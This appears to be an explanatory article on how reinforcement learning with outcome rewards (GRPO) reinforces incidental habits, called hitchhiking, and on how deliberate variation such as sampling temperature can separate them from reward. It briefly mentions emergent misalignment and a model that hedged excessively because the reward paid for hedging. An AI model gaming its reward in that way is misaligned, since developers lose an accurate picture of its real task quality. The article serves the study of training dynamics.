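# Using deliberate variation in reinforcement learning to separate incidental habits from reward

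## How does a habit that earns nothing get reinforced?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time, use it as a standard late stage of training. It suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with a set of tests. The model attempts the task, a checker scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

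An attempt always has properties besides the one that earned its score. A correct solution may also be long, open with a pet phrase, or agree with a guess the user offered. Each of these is a habit, meaning a measurable property of what the model produces, and a habit is incidental when it accompanies reward without causing it. Training can still make incidental habits more common. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking, after a similar effect in genetics, and warn that it can amplify unwanted behaviour even when the reward is exactly what the developer intended.

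When a correlation might be misleading, experimenters in other fields have a standard test, which is to deliberately vary the suspected factor and check whether the result changes with it. Trainers can do something similar with habits, for instance by sampling more randomly, changing the prompts, or comparing attempts that differ in a single trait. How well this works depends on how the training update assigns credit.

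### One score for every token

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampler draws one, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled during training. An outcome reward is a single score for the whole rollout, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, and a policy-gradient method improves it in small steps. For each token in a rollout, the method computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable in its context. It multiplies each gradient by a number reflecting how good the choice was, then adds up the results over all tokens and rollouts. This number is hard to find. Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm REINFORCE uses the reward that followed, which is right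 on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward for the prompt, removes much of the noise without changing the average update.

Estimating that baseline used to take a second network, trained alongside the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The trainer samples several rollouts for the same prompt, scores each, and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the rollout's advantage:

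A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage then multiplies the log-probability gradient of each token in the rollout. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in their contexts, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero leaves their probabilities unchanged (*DRACO*, 2026). When every rollout in a group succeeds or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no update (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026).

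Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that under an outcome reward every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. All the reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, so the reward still to come is R_i at every token. The baseline is one average for the whole group, so subtracting it gives the same result at every token. (Their version omits the division by the standard deviation, which affects only the size of the advantage here.) When a rollout succeeds because of one step in the middle, the update reinforces the preamble and the filler as strongly as that step.

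*TACO* (2026) gives an example from models that call software tools while they work. The update reinforces the tokens of a tool call whenever the attempt ends correctly, even if the call contributed nothing. It also penalises a good call if a later one spoils the answer. Full GRPO also limits how far an update can move a token's probability, which makes the tokens' contributions to the update unequal. But *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences are unrelated to what each action contributed to the outcome.

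### Eight rollouts

Suppose four of eight rollouts for one prompt succeed. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If the phrase "let me double-check" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures, the advantages of the rollouts that contain it, summed and divided by eight, come to (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. If a single parameter controlled whether the model writes the phrase, the update would raise that parameter by 0.25 times the learning rate. With the phrase in two successes and two failures, the parameter would not change. With one success and three failures, it would fall by 0.25 times the learning rate, and the phrase would become rarer.

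The calculation reinforces the double-checking phrase if it appears in a larger share of successes than of failures, whether or not double-checking helped. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. A phrase that appears in one success and three failures then gets a net push of zero, because it appears in half of each group.

One group of eight rollouts is weak evidence, though. If a habit is unrelated to success and appears in each rollout with probability one half, its push averages zero, but for a single prompt with four successes the standard deviation is about 0.18 (the variance is 8 × 1/64 × 1/4, or 1/32). About 29 prompts in 100 will show a push of at least 0.25 in either direction by chance. An update averages over many prompts, and over 128 of them the standard deviation of the chance push falls by a factor of √128,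 to about 0.016. A habit that does accompany success at the three-to-one rate keeps its push of 0.25, which is sixteen times that standard deviation.

Averaging also limits what the uniform-credit theorem implies, because the theorem concerns credit within a single rollout. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that with large groups, whole-rollout advantages recover token-level credit in expectation, so outcome rewards alone can favour effective reasoning steps. When rollouts share an opening and then diverge at a single token, and the choice of token makes no difference to success, both branches succeed equally often. Their positive and negative advantages then cancel over a large enough sample. The equal credit given to filler and insight within a rollout is therefore largely noise, and something else must explain why incidental habits survive a long training run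 with large batches.

### Luck, correlation and shared parameters

Luck also has a small effect, because chance pushes accumulate over a run like a random walk. Over 2,000 updates of 128 prompts each, the total chance push on the habit above has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which a real association of 0.25 exceeds in three updates. But nothing pulls the habit back. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO as a flow of probability among possible solutions. They find that the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct solutions stays constant on average, but noise from finite batches lets it wander. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) also treat GRPO as a kind of natural selection, but in their model the correct solution that starts out most common eventually crowds out the others.

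The disagreement appears to come from the mathematics of the update. Rad and colleagues apply the gradient to the scores behind the probabilities, so common solutions are reinforced more because they are sampled more often. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry in which that advantage cancels out. Real networks need not match either idealisation, but if Rad and colleagues' is closer, a habit can grow without any luck, merely because most correct solutions had it when training began.

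The more serious way a habit gets reinforced is through its correlation with a useful behavior in the model's own output. Suppose that a model lists the known quantities before solving in half of its rollouts, which raises its success rate, and that it ends with "let me double-check" in 80% of the rollouts with a list and 20% of those without. Suppose also that the phrase never changes an answer. Among rollouts with the same opening, the phrase then earns nothing on average, as Pang and Wang's result implies, but the list does earn credit. If training raises the share of rollouts with a list from 50% to 90%, the share with the phrase rises from 50% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) without any net reward for the phrase itself. A larger batch does not prevent this, because it only makes the estimate of the association more precise.

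However, a habit that grows quickly isn't necessarily incidental. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models with a mixed repertoire of reasoning styles on two kinds of problem, in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. After training, the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that this style suited. The models had learned to match each problem with the style that solved it, so the forward style was earning reward. Someone who saw only the final rollouts might have wrongly concluded that training favored the forward style in general.

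The remaining route is through shared parameters. A network uses the same parameters for different prompts, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one context also changes probabilities in others, including contexts that never appeared in training. Researchers have seen a drastic version of this, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in ways the training didn't cover. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as another way for emergent misalignment to arise. Updates would affect other contexts even if every token received exactly the credit it deserved. Averaging over more prompts corrects the estimate of credit, but it doesn't control where else the resulting update has effects.

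### Genes that travel together

In genetics, hitchhiking means that a variant of a gene becomes common because it lies close to another variant that natural selection favours. The hitchhiker may be useless or even mildly harmful. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh coined the term in 1974. Geneticists measure the association between two variants A and B by their linkage disequilibrium,

D = p_AB − p_A p_B

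which is the frequency with which the two occur together, minus the frequency one would expect if they were independent. This is a covariance, and the push in the example of eight rollouts is the same quantity on another scale. Success and the phrase occur together in 3/8 of the rollouts, where independence predicts 1/4, so D is 1/8. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, 1/2, gives the push of 0.25.

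Recombination wears the association down. When an organism forms eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA, so that variants which arrived together may leave separately. If this parts two genes with probability r in each generation, and no other force acts on them, then

D_t = (1 − r)^t D_0

For genes on different chromosomes, the recombination rate r is 0.5, and about a thousandth of the original association remains after ten generations. For close neighbours with r = 0.01, the association takes about 69 generations to halve, and in that time strong selection for a variant of one gene can make the neighbouring variant much more common too. The Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine, is especially prone to picking up harmful mutations this way.

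| Genetics | Training on an outcome reward |
|---|---|
| A chromosome without recombination | A rollout with a single advantage |
| The variant that selection favours | Whatever earns the reward |
| Its neutral neighbour | The incidental habit |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Covariance of habit and reward among rollouts |
| Recombination | Variation that yields success without the habit, and the habit without success |

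The last row is the most useful part of the comparison, but it is also where the comparison fails. Sexual reproduction automatically supplies recombination in every generation. In ordinary training, each batch of rollouts comes from almost the same model as the last, so the association recurs. In effect, r stays near zero unless the trainer raises it.

Shared parameters have a different counterpart in genetics, a single gene that affects two traits. Recombination cannot separate the two traits in that case. Soubki and colleagues describe the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The outcome alone doesn't show whether neighbouring genes or shared ones were responsible, and a trainer who sees a habit become more common faces much the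 same uncertainty.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an exact formula that evolutionary biologists use for the change in a trait's average under selection. Soubki and colleagues derive it for a model in training. Let s(x, a) measure how much of the habit appears in output a to prompt x, and let T be its average over everything the model might write. Let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of a given prompt and output. Probabilities sum to one before and after the update, so the average of ω under the old model is 1.

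The new average of the habit is the old population reweighted by ω, that is, E[ω s_new]. Write s_new as s + Δs, in case the measurement itself has changed, and subtract the old average:

ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]

Because ω averages 1, the first two terms together are a covariance, which leaves

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, which raises the habit when the update favours outputs that contain it. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the habit score of the same output. It is zero for habits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for habits measured inside the network, where Soubki and colleagues found it far from negligible for some features. In the eight-rollout example, suppose an update multiplies the probability of each success by 1.1 and of each failure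 by 0.9. The phrase's share of the probability rises from 50% to (3 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.9)/8 = 52.5%, and this increase of 0.025 equals the covariance of ω with the phrase.

If the mix of prompts stays fixed, the factor ω also averages 1 within each prompt, so the covariance comes entirely from differences between outputs to the same prompt. A habit that is merely more common on easy questions is therefore not reinforced by their high success rate.

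However, the equation does not show why the probabilities changed. The factor ω reflects every cause of a change, so a habit that spreads through shared parameters to an untrained prompt enters the same covariance as one that correlates with reward. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the formula by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and fits natural selection, Newton's method and stochastic gradient descent (the basic training procedure for neural networks) into the same framework. A formula this general cannot be evidence for a particular mechanism. Soubki and colleagues accept this limit and describe the equation as a method of accounting rather than forecasting.

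Their simulation is more informative because they set the cause themselves. They replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, making 8,192 pairs, with every action equally likely at the start. Each pair had a hidden quality, drawn at random, and the chance of reward depended only on that quality. Some pairs also had a trait. One setting, γ, controlled how strongly the trait was associated with quality, and another, p, controlled how common it was. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and eight samples per prompt, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

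The reward was the same in every condition, but the trait became more common wherever γ was positive and less common wherever it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not change in frequency. The possible size of the effect can be calculated from the construction. If half of all actions have the trait, γ is 0.5, and training settles on the best of the sixteen actions for each prompt, roughly five in six of the chosen actions will have the trait.

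The Price equation matched the trait's path in every condition, as it must when the trait is fixed and the calculation is exact, so the match adds no evidence for the finding. More usefully, the covariance can be estimated from samples. With 64 or more samples per update, the estimated total change ended within 0.0052 of the true total change. With fewer samples, the error was as large as 0.0244.

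Using a table also isolates correlation from the other two routes. Updating one prompt leaves the entries for all the others unchanged, so shared parameters have no effect, and luck on single prompts largely averages out over 512 of them. The simulation therefore shows that correlation is enough to change how often a trait appears, even when the trait earns nothing. It does not show how often such correlations occur in real models, and the paper's broad definition of hitchhiking makes that harder to judge. That definition includes any trait that the reward does not explicitly target, even one that helps to earn it, such as deference to a hint that is usually right.

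### Do separate gradients prevent it?

A reasonable objection to the genetic comparison is that neighbouring genes are physically attached to each other, while a network's parameters are not. Each parameter receives its own gradient at every update. Some may move together for a while, but on this view hitchhiking in a network should be rare and brief.

Although each parameter has its own gradient, credit goes to the rollout as a whole. In the analysis by Mishra and colleagues, a rollout's contribution to the update is the sum of its token gradients multiplied by a single number, its advantage. The same advantage therefore scales every parameter's component of that sum. They also measured the gradients of a model called Nemotron-4B while it trained on grade-school mathematics problems. With groups of two, four or eight rollouts, the contributions were concentrated in about two effective directions.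 The adjustments to different parameters may thus be less independent than the number of parameters suggests, though the experiment covered only one model and a selection of its layers, and did not track any habit.

The objection is largely right about accidental pairings, because the next few hundred prompts will contain the habit without the success, and the net push shrinks towards zero. The objection fails for a habit that the model regularly produces together with something useful. In the example above, separate gradients would break the link between the phrase and the list of known quantities only if the phrase affected the reward. It doesn't, so once the list is there, training neither rewards nor discourages the phrase.

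A habit can persist even if it was reinforced only briefly. As the model gets better at a prompt, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, the advantages go to zero, and the updates from that prompt stop. Outcome reward on that prompt then does nothing to reduce the habit, whatever level it has reached.

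## What has to vary for the link to break?

To separate a habit from reward, a trainer needs rollouts in which the two come apart, and an update that compares those rollouts with each other. Suppose that a share q of the rollouts for one prompt contain the habit, and that rollouts with it succeed at a rate p₁ and rollouts without it at a rate p₀. The net push on the habit, worked out as for the eight rollouts above, is

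push = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The push is zero when p₁ equals p₀, which is what the trainer hopes to arrange. It is also zero when q is 0 or 1, but then the rollouts contain no evidence about the habit at all.

### Success with the habit and without it

Overlap means that success occurs both with the habit and without it. If all eight rollouts for a prompt contain the phrase "let me double-check" and five succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure has one of −1.29. Five times 0.77 balances three times 1.29, so the phrase gets no net push in either direction. A habit that appears in 99% of rollouts fills a whole group of eight about 92% of the time, so it can last through a long training run in which few groups contain an alternative to compare it with.

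Some rollouts without the habit must also succeed, or the habit will look essential. Outcome reward is poor at making a kind of success common if the model rarely produces it to begin with. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded Alibaba's Qwen models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%, and Qwen3-8B started at zero and stayed there.

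Partial credit helped in a second test, on a single competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with outcome reward, and to 92.2% when a second model gave credit for intermediate steps. Much as with the film quotation, if the model almost never solves problems without the habit, the trainer has to supply examples of such solutions or reward the steps towards them.

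### Variation that ignores quality

Overlap isn't enough if the habit still correlates with whatever earns the reward. In the earlier example, "let me double-check" appeared mostly in rollouts that also listed the known quantities. Suppose the list raises the success rate from 30% to 70% and the phrase has no effect on success. All four combinations of phrase and success occur, but with the proportions in that example, rollouts with the phrase succeed 62% of the time and rollouts without it 38%.

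If a coin toss decided whether the phrase appeared, both rates would be 50%. The phrase would also stop spreading along with the list, because more rollouts with a list would no longer mean more rollouts with the phrase. So the variation has to come from something unrelated to the quality of the attempt, which is why experimenters assign treatments at random. Variation that the model produces by itself isn't guaranteed to meet this condition, because the model may drop the phrase mostly when it has also lost track of the problem.

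### Variation inside the comparison group

Now suppose that half the prompts in a batch are easy and half are hard. The model solves 90% of the easy ones, where its answers carry the habit, and 10% of the hard ones, where they don't. The habit itself has no effect. The average reward over the batch is 0.5, and if the trainer uses that as the baseline for every rollout, a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5 (leaving out the division by σ). Rollouts with the habit then have an average advantage of

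0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4

With a separate baseline for each prompt, a success on an easy prompt has an advantage of only +0.1 and a failure −0.9. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The +0.4 measures how easy the prompts are. It doesn't necessarily make the habit more common, because answers to easy prompts without the habit would also average +0.4, and the model cannot make both options more probable at once. The exact average update is the same whether the baseline is shared across prompts or set for each prompt. But with a shared baseline, the upward push on the habit is offset only when answers without it are sampled. If the habit appears in 95% of answers to an easy prompt, every answer has it in about two-thirds of groups of eight, and the shared baseline makes the habit more likely in nearly all of those groups. The other groups push it down harder, so the effects cancel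 on average, but in an unlucky run the model may stop producing answers without the habit before that happens. With a baseline for each prompt, a group in which every answer has the habit makes it neither more nor less likely.

GRPO's per-prompt baseline avoids this confusion but also limits what the trainer can vary. If the trainer tells the model in half of the prompts to avoid a phrase, and the model obeys, the phrase varies across the batch, but each group has it in either every response or none. The update therefore never compares responses with the phrase to responses without it.

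### Habits that help and habits that the reward pays for

A habit that becomes more common during training may have just accompanied success, helped produce it, or been rewarded directly. These cases look alike in the final rollouts but differ in what happens when the habit varies and everything else stays the same.

| What the habit does | Effect on reward | Effect on intended quality |
|---|---|---|
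| Accompanies success | None | None |
| Helps to produce success | Rises | Rises |
| Collects reward directly | Rises | None, or falls |

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of habits that help. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were trained in the same way, for 250 steps with four rollouts per prompt. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification (checking intermediate results) and more backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working). Llama showed little of either.

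The two habits could still have been incidental, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples instead contained placeholder tokens of the same total length, Llama stayed at roughly 30–35%, so the extra length was not responsible for the improvement. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

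When the examples showed four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Both of these survived when the examples paired them with backtracking alone. They may have been useful in the absence of verification, or they may have persisted only because they occurred alongside backtracking. Testing this would require comparing rollouts that all backtrack and differ only in the other habit. Qwen later stopped putting its checks into words and just tried solutions until one worked, which suggests that the wording mattered less than the search.

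A habit can also help one model and hurt another. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines "code reasoning", in which a model writes Python as part of its working although it cannot run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the rest (one table in the paper gives 35.0%). The association was reversed for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which got 39.9% right with code and 61.5% without.

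Those figures could reflect which problems each model used code for, so the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B. A test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone would therefore have justified keeping the habit in that model, but not encouraging it in Qwen2.5-7B.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes training a model with a reward that directly favoured a habit. The reward was a mixture of 80% for following instructions and 20% for hedging words such as "possibly". The model learned to do the task but hedged excessively, and its task performance declined with continued training. Even a 10% share for hedging did some damage. The sampled responses already included solved and failed tasks in both confident and hedged language, so the problem was not a lack of overlap.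 More variation would only have given the optimiser clearer evidence that hedging raises the reward. The remedy is to change the reward, but a trainer can recognise the need for this only by measuring quality in some other way.

### Does zero correlation mean zero change?

It would be natural to conclude that a habit with no correlation with reward stays where it is. Even in theory this holds only if outputs do not influence each other. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy in which each output y has a list of features φ(y), and its score, which sets its probability relative to other outputs, is a weighted sum of them. Under exact policy-gradient training, the score changes at the rate

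π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where π is an output's probability, A is its advantage, and the sum covers all other outputs z. An output with zero advantage can therefore still rise. If a similar output has a probability of 0.3, an advantage of +0.4 and a feature overlap of 0.5 with it, that output adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06 to the rate.

A random reward removes even this influence on average, because every output has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 by a simulated coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct answers. The share of responses that used code reasoning rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

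Some of the gain in accuracy may come from how the researchers measured it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their models' starting accuracy incorrectly. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score. But a low starting score would not explain why the model wrote more code.

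In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in code reasoning under coin-toss rewards to clipping, the limit GRPO places on how far an update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 2% gets no further upward push once it reaches 2.4%. A token at 85% would have to reach 102%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model already does most. This is not because a common style of answer collects more chance rewards than a rare one, since it also collects more chance penalties and the group baseline makes the two balance. When the researchers disabled clipping, the rise in code reasoning did not recur over 650 steps, and accuracy rose or fell by chance depending on the random seed.

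Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it considers only size. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages close to zero, while the correction may consistently push in one direction. A steady bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would equal the typical accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) updates. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, as one would expect if clipping favours common tokens.

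Their own explanation for the gains is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already answers mostly correctly. In support, they report improvements in a strong 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But they measure damage as the advantage that correct rollouts lose when random rewards replace true ones, and a smaller loss of advantage does not explain why a model improves.

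Others think the model was recalling answers it had seen before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that during training Qwen got better at predicting the memorised answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. They saw no such divergence in Llama or OLMo, though the runs they tracked for this rewarded wrong answers rather than assigning rewards at random. Memorisation could explain why accuracy rose once the model's habits had shifted, but not why an uninformative reward shifted them.

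It also cannot be the whole explanation for accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on the same rollouts, with the same random rewards, for newly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of the main stage of the model's original training and the other from shortly afterwards. When the later version had written the rollouts, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the effect of the same random rewards depended on the model being trained.

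In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. These are the best results, and the runs varied widely. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but training on them can still change the model. The scatter looks much like a random walk, except that the instruction and the starting model affected how far accuracy could move.

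The choice of prompts also matters. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied conversations. The narrow set reproduced the gains, while the broad set barely improved accuracy on one mathematics benchmark, lowered it on another, and made the model's outputs more random. But a narrow set did not always improve performance. A version of OLMo 3 trained on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following dropped by only two or three points. With a broad set, all three scores collapsed.

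Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow prompts make a model give the answers it already favours more often, which helps if those answers are right. The prompt sets differed in size and repetition as well as in subject, so breadth alone may not explain the result. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as unresolved, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

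Rewarding correct answers may be the most useful comparison for someone trying to remove a habit. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it initially made code reasoning more common, as random rewards did. The frequency later fell as Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at solving problems in ordinary language, but it stayed high with random rewards. Decorrelating a habit from reward likewise creates no pressure to reduce it.

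## What does a higher sampling temperature do?

The simplest way to get more rollouts without an entrenched habit is to sample more randomly. A trainer does this by raising the temperature, T, and need not have any particular habit in mind. Before drawing a token, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

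where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures bring likely and unlikely tokens closer together, and lower ones widen the gap.

### The gain and the cost

Suppose that a single token decides whether a rollout has a habit, and that at T = 1 the model chooses the habit 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. At T = 1.5 the odds fall to 19^(2/3), or about 7.1 to 1, and the habit's share falls to about 88%. A group of 16 rollouts then contains an average of two without the habit, up from 0.8. The proportion of groups with no such rollout falls from 44% to 12%, so many more groups contain rollouts both with and without the habit, which a comparison needs.

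But the temperature applies to every other token too. If the model chooses a correct token over a single wrong one 99% of the time, T = 1.5 reduces that to about 95.5%. The chance of getting 100 such tokens right in a row falls from 37% to 1%. A model can sometimes recover from a wrong token, but extra rollouts without the habit are of little use if almost none of them succeed.

Raising the temperature can cause more errors with a real vocabulary than in the two-way example, because the remaining 1% may be spread over many wrong tokens. If 100 wrong tokens share it equally, the correct token's probability falls to 82%. Trainers often limit this with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p. In the two-way example, a cutoff of p = 0.95, applied after the temperature, excludes the error because the correct token alone reaches 95.5%. It keeps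 the alternative to the habit because the habit reaches only 88%. At T = 1, the same cutoff would exclude every rollout without the habit.

Sampling a larger group of rollouts at T = 1 avoids the extra errors that come with a higher temperature, but it takes more computing time. About 40 rollouts at T = 1 contain as many without the habit as 16 do at T = 1.5. In *T1* (2025), which trained reasoning models from the Qwen and GLM families, accuracy also rose faster with more rollouts per prompt.

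Raising the temperature can even make a habit more common. Suppose a rollout has 20 places where the model might write "let me double-check", and it does so 14% of the time at each. The phrase then appears at least once in 95% of rollouts, as in the first example. Sampling at T = 1.5 raises the 14% to 23%, and the share of rollouts containing the phrase rises to 99.5%.

Changing the sampling temperature also leaves the model itself unchanged until the next training update. If users later sample at T = 0.6, a common setting in evaluations, a single-token habit with a 95% probability at T = 1 will appear 99.3% of the time.

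### Choices that bring others with them

Many features of a rollout follow from an early choice of approach. A model that starts by defining a Python function will probably go on to write variable names, comments and a return statement, even if the sampler introduces small variations. Random tokens may therefore change the wording of a solution without separating most of the habits that occur together.

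At T = 1.5, the phrase "let me double-check" from the earlier example would appear in 72% of rollouts with a list of known quantities, down from 80%, and in 28% of rollouts without one, up from 20%. Even if the extra randomness caused no errors, rollouts with the phrase would still succeed 59% of the time and those without it 41%, compared with 62% and 38% before. A stronger link would weaken even less, with shares of 99% and 1% becoming 95.5% and 4.5%.

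Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, measured variety in wording and variety in planning separately. Both measures use entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Token entropy applies this formula to the model's choice of next token. For what they call semantic entropy, the researchers compiled a list of phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and applied the formula to how often each phrase appeared.

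As Qwen models trained, the entropy of their routine tokens fell while the variety of their planning phrases increased. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Much of the randomness in a model's output therefore affects its phrasing or calculation rather than its approach.

They also tried an entropy bonus, a term added to the training objective that favours less certain token choices. On Qwen2.5-7B it raised token entropy and made responses longer, but accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.4%, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. The differences on the other tests were smaller, and the bonus did better on one of them.

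Wang and colleagues' own method, which gives extra credit to planning phrases, reached 80.2% on MATH-500, but it can also reinforce useless habits. A planning phrase gets 1.2 times the usual credit in a success and only 0.8 times the usual penalty in a failure, so a useless phrase that appears equally often in both becomes more common. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness because it counts phrases without distinguishing a new plan from a verbal tic.

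### Comparisons of training temperature

Most published comparisons measure accuracy. The table gives results from three papers: *T1*; *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model; and *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). All three used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

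| Study and model | Training temperature | AIME, % correct | Second test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T1*, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9 | 19.1 | 78.2 (MATH-500) |
| | 1.1 | 29.0 | 84.6 |
| | 1.2 | 29.3 | 86.4 |
| | 1.3 | 24.3 | 84.6 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, 7B | 0.6 | 64.6 | 50.1 (LiveCodeBench v5) |
| | 0.85 | 67.6 | 52.1 |
| | 1.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.0 | 18.0 | 28.7 (Minerva) |
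| | 1.2 | 17.5 | 31.9 |

An intermediate temperature did best in both of the wider comparisons, 1.2 in one and 0.85 in the other. Some of the differences in score between temperatures are small. For AceReason, random sampling in the evaluation alone gives the AIME score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

Training in *T1* often collapsed within a few steps at temperatures of 1.0 or below. The researchers suggest, without testing this directly, that once a model starts repeating itself or writing nonsense, a low temperature makes it hard to sample the coherent responses it needs to recover. If so, a bad habit persisted for lack of overlap. They also found that min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, made repetition worse and cut the AIME score at T = 1.2 from 29.3% to 11.5%.

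*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already produced long chains of reasoning. Reward and AIME accuracy fell early in training at 0.6, while reward at 1.2 started lower but eventually overtook it. The higher temperature also did better late in training, when one might expect exploration to matter less. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write code better at higher temperatures within the range 0.6 to 1.0, but these risked making its output steadily more random.

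### Why the extra variety runs out

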